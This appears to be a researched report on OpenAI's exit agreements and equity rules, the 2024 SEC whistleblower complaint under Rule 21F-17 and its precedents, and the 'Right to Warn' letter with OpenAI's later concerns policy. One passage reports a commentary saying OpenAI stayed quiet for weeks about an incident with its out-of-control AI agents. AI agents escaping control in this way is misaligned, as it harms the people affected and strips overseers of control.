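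OpenAI had the power to buy out former employees at fair market value. This was more alarming because people who received units had been required to report the grants to the IRS as worth $0. Some asked whether they could lose their equity for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

In the week before 24 June, OpenAI announced new rules through the software it used to manage staff equity. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described the changes.

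| Subject | Earlier practice | Policy of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most a former employee could sell | $2 million in at least two rounds, against $10 million for current staff | Same limit as current staff |
| Former staff at competitors | Separate transactions outside the tender | Same treatment as other former staff |
| Forced sale at fair market value | Allowed at OpenAI's "sole and absolute discretion" | OpenAI will not enforce the power and will revise its documents |
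| Too many sellers for the available buyers | Former staff usually sold later | Current staff have priority |

The priority for current staff could undo much of the equal treatment. In December 2024 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from roughly 400 current and former employees. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* that about $2 billion of stock was eligible. Everyone had the same $10 million limit, but if too many people wanted to sell, OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million, while eligible current staff could still sell the full $10 million. In the worst case, former staff would have been no better off than under the old limit.

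OpenAI let current employees donate some of their vested equity to charity, which brings tax benefits, but the June policy still did not guarantee former employees the same chance. OpenAI has since opened donations to former employees with eligible shares, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

### What remained in force, and whether the release held

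None of these changes gave former employees permission to disclose confidential information. The May emails did not cancel the confidentiality agreement that employees had signed when hired, even for those OpenAI released from the entire exit agreement.

The later record on equity is mostly reassuring. Former employees remained eligible in the SoftBank sale. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that they were again among the planned sellers in August 2025, although talks were at an early stage. These reports show that OpenAI did not exclude former staff as a group, but not how it treated individual critics.

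There appears to be no publicly known case of OpenAI suing a released employee for criticism or keeping one out of an equity sale. Former staff have criticised the company openly, including the twelve who asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit in 2025. But OpenAI was not known to have enforced the clause before May 2024 either, so the absence of lawsuits is only modest evidence that the emails changed its behaviour. The emails' legal force will remain uncertain unless OpenAI tries to go back on them.

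## The complaint to the SEC under Rule 21F-17

In June 2024, soon after OpenAI sent its release emails, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about its contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments in the US. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede reports to the SEC. On the SEC's reading, a company can break this rule by having people sign a contract that restricts such reports, even if it never enforces the contract, so OpenAI's promise to stop enforcing its clauses did not rule out a violation.

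### What the rule forbids

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, set up a programme to reward people who report securities violations. The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which took effect in August 2011, to stop employers from undermining the programme. Paragraph (a) of the rule, published in the government's online eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits "any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible violation. Its only example is enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a person.

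The rule covers communications about a "possible" securities law violation, so an employee does not need proof before contacting the SEC. After that, paragraph (b) lets SEC staff talk to the employee directly without the consent of the company's lawyers. Paragraph (a) makes an exception for agreements that protect information about the legal representation of a client, so a company's own lawyers are less free to talk to the SEC than its engineers are.

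The rule does not mention drafting a contract or asking someone to sign it, but the SEC took the position that these acts could violate the rule in its first case over a confidentiality agreement, against KBR, a Houston engineering company. KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement that barred them from discussing "any particulars regarding this interview" without "the prior authorization of the Law Department" (quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Brings First Whistleblower Enforcement Action Involving Employee Confidentiality*). Witnesses who talked could lose their jobs. Some of the investigations concerned possible securities violations, so a witness who obeyed the statement literally could not go to the SEC without KBR's permission.

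KBR paid $130,000 to settle the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) without admitting or denying the charges. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting, and KBR said it had never done so or enforced its confidentiality statement. The SEC objected in *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) that a blanket ban has a "potential chilling effect" on people's willingness to come forward.

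A clause that succeeds in deterring people from contacting the SEC leaves little evidence, because the agency never hears from them. If the SEC had to find someone a clause had silenced before fining a company, it could act only against clauses that had failed to silence people completely. This is a reason to fine companies even when there is no known victim, though doing so may seem harsh. The SEC did find a victim in a later case against D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm that mainly advises hedge funds. *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co., L.P.* (2023) reports that the firm's contracts initially discouraged a former employee from talking to SEC staff.

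### Why the rule can reach a private company

The rule applies to any "person," including private companies such as OpenAI. In September 2023, the SEC (2023) used it against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. Jason Burt, who directed the SEC's Denver office, warned that "both private and public companies" must not use separation agreements to discourage staff from contacting the agency. The law firm Wiley used the case to warn its clients in *Think Because You Are a Private Company*.

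There is good reason for the rule to cover private companies, since they also raise money by selling securities and can defraud the buyers. OpenAI had sold interests in itself to investors and arranged for staff to sell them units. If it had lied to them about its finances or products, an employee might have been the only person able to tell the SEC.

Keith Paul Bishop, a lawyer, pointed out in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule's wording could seemingly apply to anyone. His question has some force, because the SEC wrote the rule itself and a court could decide that Congress gave it less power than the wording suggests. The leading cases do not settle this, since KBR, Monolith, D. E. Shaw and J.P. Morgan Securities all agreed to orders instead of contesting them. But the SEC could much more easily justify applying the rule to a company that sells its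 own securities to outside investors than to just anyone, and OpenAI would have had trouble distinguishing itself from Monolith.

### The letter to Gensler

The Washington Post first reported the letter, which it obtained from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Grassley's office told the Associated Press that legally protected whistleblowers had provided the letter, according to the AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Neither OpenAI nor the SEC immediately answered the AP's request for comment.

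Kohn's law firm published its own summary on 13 July. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), he alleged four defects in OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
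- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The firm kept the details of the underlying complaint confidential to protect its clients and the investigation it wanted. Outsiders can therefore check the allegations only against OpenAI documents that became public in other ways, mainly the exit papers that Vox published in May.

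#### Criticism with no exception for the SEC

A report to the SEC that a company has misled its investors will almost certainly disparage the company, and the SEC is a third party. Someone who signed a non-disparagement clause with no exception for such reports could reasonably fear that making one would breach it, and OpenAI's exit papers put the signer's equity at risk.

D. E. Shaw's employment agreements raised a similar problem. They defined confidential information to include anything staff learned at work that could be "deleterious" to the firm if outsiders heard it. Employees could disclose such information if the law or an official order required it, but the SEC objected that the agreements made no exception for employees who approached the agency voluntarily.

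This allegation looks weak if judged only by the 2024 general release that Vox published, which had an exception for reports to federal agencies. Kohn's complaint may have concerned older releases or other contracts.

#### Permission to report

An employee who must ask the company for consent reveals that they are thinking of reporting it, and so loses their anonymity. The company can then refuse, or prepare its defence before the SEC knows there is anything to investigate. KBR's statement is the plainest example of such a consent requirement. D. E. Shaw's exit letters and termination agreements also reminded many departing staff that they could not disclose confidential information to third parties without the firm's written authorisation.

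OpenAI's release had a similar consent requirement. The release's exception for government agencies would again have helped the company, at least with people who noticed that it overrode the requirement. Kohn's objection is very strong when a contract has no such exception, because the SEC has punished companies for this kind of requirement since its first case under the rule.

Companies can fix a violation of Rule 21F-17 without giving up confidentiality. KBR revised its confidentiality statement to say that nothing in it stopped employees from "reporting possible violations of federal law or regulation" to government agencies (quoted in National Law Review, *SEC Says Employee Confidentiality Agreement Violates Dodd-Frank*). It added that they did not need the company's approval to make these reports. KBR's secrets were still protected from competitors and the press.

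A general policy may not satisfy Rule 21F-17 if the company leaves its contracts uncorrected. In 2017, D. E. Shaw emailed all its employees that no agreement stopped them from giving information to regulators, and put similar language in its policies. It did not correct its employment agreement until 2019 or its release until 2023, and the SEC still treated the uncorrected contracts as violations. A departing employee may have only the contract to consult, and may not remember an email from years before.

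#### Secrecy about the agreement

A contract that unlawfully restricts reports to the SEC is evidence of a violation, but signers who cannot reveal its terms cannot show it to the agency. They also find it harder to learn from each other that the terms are unusual or that other people have ignored them safely.

The closest precedent involved customers rather than employees. From 2020 to 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities asked clients who had received a credit or settlement above $1,000 to sign a release. They had to keep secret "the existence or terms of this Agreement" and any other information about the account. They could answer questions from the SEC but could not contact the agency on their own initiative. The SEC (2024) found that this restriction broke the rule, which is meant to encourage reports. At least 362 clients had signed, and the firm paid $18 million.

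OpenAI's exit papers also had a secrecy term. But the J.P. Morgan order does not show that requiring secrecy about an agreement is unlawful by itself, because J.P. Morgan's clients also had to stay silent about the dispute that led to the agreement. OpenAI could have argued that its exception for government agencies let signers give those agencies the agreement. The case against OpenAI would then depend on whether an ordinary reader of the release would have understood the exception that way.

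#### Giving up a reward

Whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million, according to CFO Dive, so an employee whose report led the SEC to collect $20 million could receive $2 million to $6 million. Losing that award could decide whether reporting is worth the risk for someone who may never work in the industry again. A contract that takes away the award therefore discourages reports even if it expressly permits them.

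Monolith's separation agreements assured departing staff that nothing would limit their right to file a claim with a government agency, as JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions* notes. But the agreements also made signers give up the right to recover money if an agency investigated. Twenty-two people signed between 2020 and 2023. The SEC found that Monolith had removed an important incentive to report, and the company agreed to pay $225,000.

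This allegation fits OpenAI's published release best. OpenAI also allowed signers to go to an agency but made them give up money the agency might win for them. But OpenAI's waiver covered money from OpenAI, whereas the SEC pays awards from a government fund, so a lawyer might conclude that the waiver did not affect SEC awards at all. Many departing employees, with seven days to sign, would probably not have noticed the distinction, and the SEC could have argued that this confusion was itself an impediment.

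#### Money that depends on signing

D. E. Shaw is also the nearest precedent for the pressure OpenAI put on people through their equity, although the comparison has limits. About 400 departing employees had to sign releases to receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Some had to return deferred pay they had already received if they did not sign. The release included a declaration that they had made no complaint to any government agency, so an employee who had secretly reported the firm had to lie, reveal the report or lose the money.

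The SEC, which fined D. E. Shaw $10 million, objected to the firm making deferred pay depend on a declaration about complaints. It did not object to the firm asking for a release of claims in return for that pay. OpenAI's published release does not appear to have required such a declaration. The SEC could still have decided that the threat to vested equity made any impediment in the release worse, because the threat gave people a strong reason to sign and then to interpret the terms cautiously.

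### What Kohn asked the SEC to do

Kohn asked for an investigation and four further steps, which his firm's press release lists. He wanted the SEC to:

- make OpenAI produce every contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement
- make it tell all past and current employees about its violations and their right to report to the SEC
- fine it for all the improper agreements
- direct it to correct the "culture of secrecy" they had created

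Producing the contracts would have shown how much OpenAI's terms varied between years and between people, which is the main factual question. The notices to staff would also have filled a gap left by the May emails, which allowed criticism of OpenAI but did not explain that people could give the SEC company documents and collect an award. When D. E. Shaw settled, it was writing to former staff to explain that they could contact the SEC without the firm's approval. Monolith had told its former employees that they could still receive awards.

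OpenAI's May concessions did not guarantee that it would avoid an SEC penalty. KBR, Monolith, D. E. Shaw and J.P. Morgan Securities had all corrected their contracts or contacted signers by the time they settled, but they still paid penalties. Corrections can reduce the penalty, as the SEC said they had for Monolith.

The size of a fine would have depended heavily on how the SEC counted violations. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement* argued that each contract is a separate violation and deserves its own full penalty, of either $510,962 or $1,116,140. At the lower figure, the 400 releases at D. E. Shaw would have cost the firm about $204 million, roughly twenty times what it paid. If 500 people had signed OpenAI's agreements, the same method would produce a fine of more than $250 million. The SEC's settlements suggest it would have sought far less.

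Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, asked the SEC to rule on the contracts and to investigate any misconduct that employees "may have been intimidated from disclosing". He called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act and possible violations of obstruction of justice laws. Kohn is an advocate, and his clients might be entitled to an award if the SEC fined OpenAI more than $1 million. His complaint could still be right, but this is a reason to rely more on the contracts and the SEC's earlier orders than on his description of them.

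### Grassley's questions to OpenAI

Grassley had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade. On 1 August 2024, he wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI's agreements "may be stifling" employees who wanted to make protected disclosures to regulators. His staff had already spoken to OpenAI on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. In the letter, Grassley (2024) asked for answers to three questions by 15 August.

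He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements, and he requested copies of any new versions. His questions covered more than the company's public promises in May, which mostly concerned exit papers. An employee who never signed an exit agreement could still have a hiring contract with no exception for reporting to regulators.

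Grassley also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. Refusals would have been strong evidence that the consent requirement blocked reports. No requests at all would have been harder to interpret, since employees might have had nothing to report, known they did not need permission, or been afraid to identify themselves.

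His remaining question was how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since the start of 2023, and the basis and outcome of each. An answer could have shown whether the agency was acting on the whistleblowers' complaint.

### The complaint's outcome and later enforcement

Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint. His firm's statements and the Associated Press report record no finding or penalty against OpenAI, but they date from July 2024, when the SEC had little time to act. The agency generally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings charges, so an inquiry could have ended without an announcement. The SEC usually has five years to seek a civil penalty, and OpenAI was still using its old exit papers in the spring of 2024, so a case over the most recent signatures would still be possible.

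Gensler left the SEC in January 2025, but the agency continued to apply the rule. On 22 May 2026, it announced a settlement with the shoe retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements had required departing staff to give up SEC whistleblower awards. About 148 people signed the agreements between July 2020 and June 2024, including senior executives and employees in finance and legal roles, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers. Foot Locker paid $148,000 without admitting the findings. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight described the case as evidence that the SEC was continuing its earlier approach.

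The SEC also dropped its "no-deny" policy that month, which had barred defendants who settled from publicly denying its allegations, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) noted. A company that settles a whistleblower case may now be able to claim publicly that its contracts never impeded anyone.

| Case | Who signed | What impeded reports | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
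| KBR, 2015 | Witnesses in internal investigations | Needed the legal department's permission to discuss the interview | $130,000 |
| Monolith Resources, 2023 | 22 departing employees | Gave up whistleblower awards | $225,000 |
| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | New employees, and about 400 leavers | Needed consent to disclose; leavers declared they had made no complaints | $10 million |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | At least 362 clients | Could answer the SEC but not approach it | $18 million |
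| Foot Locker, 2026 | About 148 departing employees | Gave up whistleblower awards | $148,000 |

Foot Locker's penalty was $1,000 per signer, and J.P. Morgan Securities' was almost $50,000. At those rates, OpenAI's fine would be between $500,000 and $25 million if 500 people had signed. A fine near the lower end seems more likely, because the SEC imposed the two largest penalties on financial firms it directly supervises, and OpenAI's published waiver most resembles Monolith's and Foot Locker's. Such a fine would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to contact everyone who had signed would probably have mattered more to former employees than the fine.

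### Dangerous but lawful systems

Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. It does not protect an interview with a journalist, a post on X or a warning to the public. It covers a report to the SEC that an AI system is dangerous only if the danger is connected to a possible securities violation.

A safety failure can become a securities matter when a company misleads investors about it. Suppose a company tells investors that it completes a fixed set of safety tests before every launch, but an employee knows it skipped several. If the tests were important to investors, the statement may be fraudulent, and the employee can report it to the SEC under the rule's protection. If the company instead discloses to investors that it has shortened its tests and that the model may cause serious harm, the SEC may have nothing to investigate, even though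 the model is just as dangerous.

Grassley's letter cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, to meet its own deadline. Rushing a test is not in itself a securities violation. *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Luskin, 2024) reports that Kohn nevertheless recommended that people with concerns about AI safety file anonymous, confidential complaints with the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. That is sensible advice for someone who can connect the concern to fraud, but anyone else may be sending confidential material to an agency with no power over the problem, under a rule that may not protect them.

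### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

An employee who reports to the government can also be sued over trade secrets, which are valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A separate law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, addresses this risk. Luskin, who worked for Kohn's firm, listed the act's whistleblower provision, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), among the laws that OpenAI's agreements may have violated.

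The provision gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in a court filing made under seal, which keeps the document out of public view.

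This is broader than Rule 21F-17 in some ways, because the suspected violation can concern any law and the official can work for any level of government. An engineer who believed that a company had broken a state safety law could take confidential test results to the state's attorney general, even if no investor had been misled. The engineer could also show the results to a lawyer first, which is useful if they are unsure whether the conduct was illegal.

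But the provision grants immunity only from liability under trade-secret law. It does not expressly override a confidentiality agreement, which may also protect information that is not a trade secret. A company could try to sue for breach of contract, although a court might refuse to enforce the agreement against someone who reported a crime. The provision also gives the SEC no power to fine a company whose contracts discourage reports.

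Any employee contract that governs confidential information must mention the immunity or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that omits this notice can still sue the employee under the Act, but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees. The omission does not void the agreement or remove the employee's immunity.

The immunity does not apply if the test results reveal a serious danger but no suspected breach of any law, even if the engineer gives them to a government official in confidence. It does not cover giving them to a newspaper, whether or not the engineer suspects a breach.

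## The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for protection when warning people, including the public, about AI systems that are dangerous but legal, because securities and trade-secret law do not cover such cases. The letter appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from its ban on criticism. It called on AI companies to commit to four principles.

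### Who signed

Seven of the signers gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. The six anonymous signers were four current and two former OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

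Nanda was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. He said he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers, and he signed partly to make clear that the letter was not just about OpenAI. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said that several current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Kokotajlo had risked his vested equity by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the equity at nearly $2 million.

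### Why the signers thought employees had to speak

AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders do not, such as what the systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The signers wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Companies also had financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signers did not think special corporate structures could change that. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them.

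Hilton gave an example in a post, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI had promised to follow its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. If commercial pressure left a team too little time to follow it properly, the public would have no good way to find out, and a team member who noticed could complain only to OpenAI.

Ordinary whistleblower law would not have helped that employee much, because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports about violations of any federal, state or local law, made inside the company or to a government agency, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. But a company that rushes a safety test it had only volunteered to run has not necessarily broken any law. Mowshowitz, discussing an article by Kokotajlo's lawyer,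 Lawrence Lessig, concluded that AI regulation can help whistleblowers even if it is hard to enforce, because it makes dangerous conduct reportable. California has since passed a law on frontier AI, so the signers' complaint has less force there than it did in 2024. A federal bill that would protect reports about dangers to public safety was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

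The signers also doubted that companies would voluntarily share what they knew, and there is now some evidence to support that doubt. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about at least one incident involving its out-of-control AI agents, until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Koch campaigns on behalf of AI whistleblowers and his examples come from one company, but this is the kind of delay the signers were worried about.

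### Trade secrets and other confidential information

The letter is short, and its principles leave room for interpretation. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explained how he understood them. He defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future.

Saunders also distinguished trade secrets from other confidential information. He described trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how a company's AI and software work, which another organisation could use to copy them. He described confidential information as including this and everything else that is non-public, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. If managers openly said at work that they did not care whether their AI system made fair decisions,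 an employee who repeated this outside would reveal nothing about how the system works, but would probably breach a typical confidentiality agreement.

On Saunders's reading, the principles would allow employees to share the following:

| Principle | Who may hear the concern | Ordinary confidential information | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans on risk-related criticism | Anyone | Not covered | Not covered |
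| Anonymous channel | Board, regulators, independent organisation | Yes, if related to the concern | Yes, if related to the concern |
| Culture of open criticism | Anyone, including the public | Yes, if related to the concern | No |
| No retaliation after other processes fail | The public | Yes, but no more than necessary | Yes, but no more than necessary |

How much employees could say depends on what counts as a trade secret. Under Saunders's definition, the result of a failed safety test usually would not count, because a competitor could not rebuild the model from it. But xAI has counted performance metrics as trade secrets, and a company that did the same could accept the principle of open criticism and still leave its employees able to say very little. The letter asks only that trade secrets be "appropriately protected" and does not specify who decides what they are.

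### What companies would have to change

#### Bans on criticism

A company that agreed to the letter's terms would have to stop putting non-disparagement clauses in its contracts, or at least exempt risk-related criticism, and stop enforcing the clauses people had already signed. It also could not punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This wording seems to cover excluding a former employee from a tender offer as well as cancelling their equity. The company could still ban criticism unrelated to risk, such as complaints about a manager's personality.

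This is the easiest principle to grant because the company loses only some control over its reputation and does not have to let anyone reveal confidential information. OpenAI had already conceded much of the principle before the letter appeared, and Anthropic later made its own written promise. Not every company has adopted it. Google said in late 2026 that it would not enforce a lifetime clause against people who left, but it did not change existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

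#### An anonymous channel

The signers wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A company would need a system whose anonymity employees could check, and would have to accept that outsiders could hear about a problem at the same time as its managers.

Saunders thought a telephone line to a single board member would be inadequate, because that person could tell who was calling and might want to avoid embarrassment. He proposed that concerns go simultaneously to every director and to outside experts at an independent organisation with no incentive to play them down. The organisation would have to protect the company's secrets, but could warn the public that it had received several serious concerns and did not think the company was handling them responsibly.

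Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 shows why anonymity might matter even for a report to the board. He said that he sent directors a memo about poor security after a major incident, and that HR officially warned him for it. OpenAI's main stated reason for dismissing him was that he had leaked information in a document shared with outside researchers. He said the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo. This is only Aschenbrenner's account, though Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after he gave it.

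#### A culture of open criticism

Companies would have to let employees raise risk-related concerns in public as long as the employees protect trade secrets. Saunders imagined a company that encourages staff to post each month about how its safety work is going, including what is going badly. In his view, the company would not meet the principle if it quietly reprimanded everyone who posted something negative. He did not think the principle should protect an employee who used a post to attack their manager over something unrelated.

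This demand requires more of companies than Mowshowitz suggests. He thought it should be uncontroversial, although he doubted companies would meet it. Confidentiality agreements like xAI's cover nearly all non-public information, and a company following Saunders's reading would have to let employees publish some of it without permission. That is a bigger concession than letting them say they disagree with the company.

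#### Public disclosure after other processes fail

The last principle would stop companies from retaliating against people who publicly share confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". The signers accepted that employees should avoid revealing more than necessary and start with the anonymous process if an adequate one exists.

In Saunders's example, a company promises to answer concerns within 30 days. An employee reports a concern, hears nothing in that time, and then speaks to a reporter, keeping the confidential details to a minimum. Saunders thought the company should not punish her. He did not extend the same protection to someone who ignores a working process and posts intellectual property on Twitter.

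The difficult cases lie between these. The company might answer within 30 days that its experts have considered the concern and disagree. The employee may then think the process has failed, while the company thinks it worked. The letter does not give anyone the job of settling the dispute.

As written, the principle would also have let employees go public immediately wherever there was no adequate process. When Axios asked about the letter for *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. Neither was the independent organisation the signers had asked for, so they could reasonably have said that the condition for going public was already met.

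This makes it the hardest principle for a company to accept. The company would have to give up the right to dismiss or sue someone for revealing confidential information, including trade secrets, and it could not undo the disclosure if the employee turned out to be wrong. But unless employees have some fallback, a company has less reason to build a reporting process that works.

### Objections and replies

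Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protections in some form but called the letter "a serious error". In posts that Mowshowitz reproduced, he warned that leaks from AI companies can be "outright dangerous" even when the leaker means well. Technical details about a powerful model could help someone copy or misuse it.

This is a good objection to the wording of the last principle, which has no exception for dangerous technical knowledge. The signers could have added one without losing much, since a useful warning rarely needs such details. An employee can reveal that a company launched a model after it failed a safety test without explaining how to build the model. Achiam suggested protecting discussions of risk that contain no confidential material, but that would still stop employees from sharing their best evidence.

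Achiam also thought the letter would damage trust between colleagues. He argued that staff at AI companies could already talk publicly about the risks of AI, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to share such information, he thought, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this did not have to happen. Colleagues had asked for her views on ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience answers only part of Achiam's argument, because an objection in a meeting is less threatening than a later disclosure to the press. But Achiam's description of staff freely discussing risk is hard to reconcile with the fact that four current OpenAI employees signed the letter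 anonymously.

Achiam also complained that safety staff would have "carte blanche" to disclose information based on their own judgement. Mowshowitz thought this overstated, since the letter requires people to use an adequate process first, but he agreed that the last principle went too far. He preferred an honour system, in which people break confidentiality only in an extreme case and accept the consequences. He also distinguished between dismissing someone, taking their equity and suing them. He thought it reasonable to ask companies, at a minimum, not to sue or blacklist people for raising the alarm.

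An honour system would discourage careless leaks, but it would also discourage justified warnings from people who cannot afford to lose their jobs or fight a lawsuit. Mowshowitz's distinction suggests a better compromise, in which a company could keep the right to dismiss someone who reveals its secrets but promise not to seek damages from them or touch their vested equity. Employees would still have a strong reason to be careful, but a mistake would not ruin them.

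Other critics thought the signers had said too little about the dangers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times report was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. *The open letter a disappointing focus on legalities over critical issues*, a commentary from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, urged the former OpenAI employees to speak out immediately and accept the financial risk.

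Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of detail. In InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, Hilton similarly said that even after OpenAI's reversal on non-disparagement, employees might fear "being fired and sued for damages" for a disclosure. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it, because people with nothing alarming to reveal would also have given few details. The letter is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had hidden a particular danger. This is not a strong objection to the letter's proposals, which Nanda supported although he had nothing to disclose.

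### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI agreed in its public response that "rigorous debate is crucial" but did not adopt the four principles. In October 2024 it published its Raising Concerns Policy, which it revised in January 2026. The current version grants some of what the signers wanted.

The clearest improvement concerns dangers that involve no rule violation. The 2024 policy's examples of AI safety issues were violations of laws, regulations or company policies. It directed complaints about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions. The 2026 policy covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, which is close to Saunders's definition of a risk-related concern. The policy's examples include gaps in the launch process and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework.

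Employees can report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify them, but does not explain in the policy how an employee could verify this. The Compliance team reviews the concern with subject experts. It may pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already considered the decision. An employee has no guaranteed route to the board. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that Koch founded, assessed the policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It also found no way to appeal and no clear guarantee that Compliance is independent of executives.

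The policy also sets a weaker timetable for AI safety concerns than for misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the employee when the review has finished, so someone following Saunders's example would not know when to conclude that the process had failed.

The policy permits reports to government authorities, which meets part of the demand for an outside channel. It does not list private safety organisations among the outside authorities, even those with the expertise the signers had in mind. Regulators can also open channels without a company's help. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential portal that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened for AI workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct.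 In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI has not accepted public disclosure as a last resort, except where the law requires it. It defends its ban on revealing trade secrets by citing the technology's importance to US national security. That is a serious reason to protect model designs and security measures, but a much weaker one for keeping secret a record that shows managers ignored a failed test.

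A policy may also give less protection than its wording suggests. AIWI warns that a promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court beyond what the law already requires, and it advises employees to see an independent lawyer before reporting a serious concern. It cites research finding that people who reported internally accounted for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers try their employer first, so this figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting.

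### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

Employees and outsiders can find these gaps because OpenAI's policy is public. In July 2025, at an event on Capitol Hill, AIWI launched a campaign calling on other AI companies to publish their policies. AIWI (2025) named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that had not done so.

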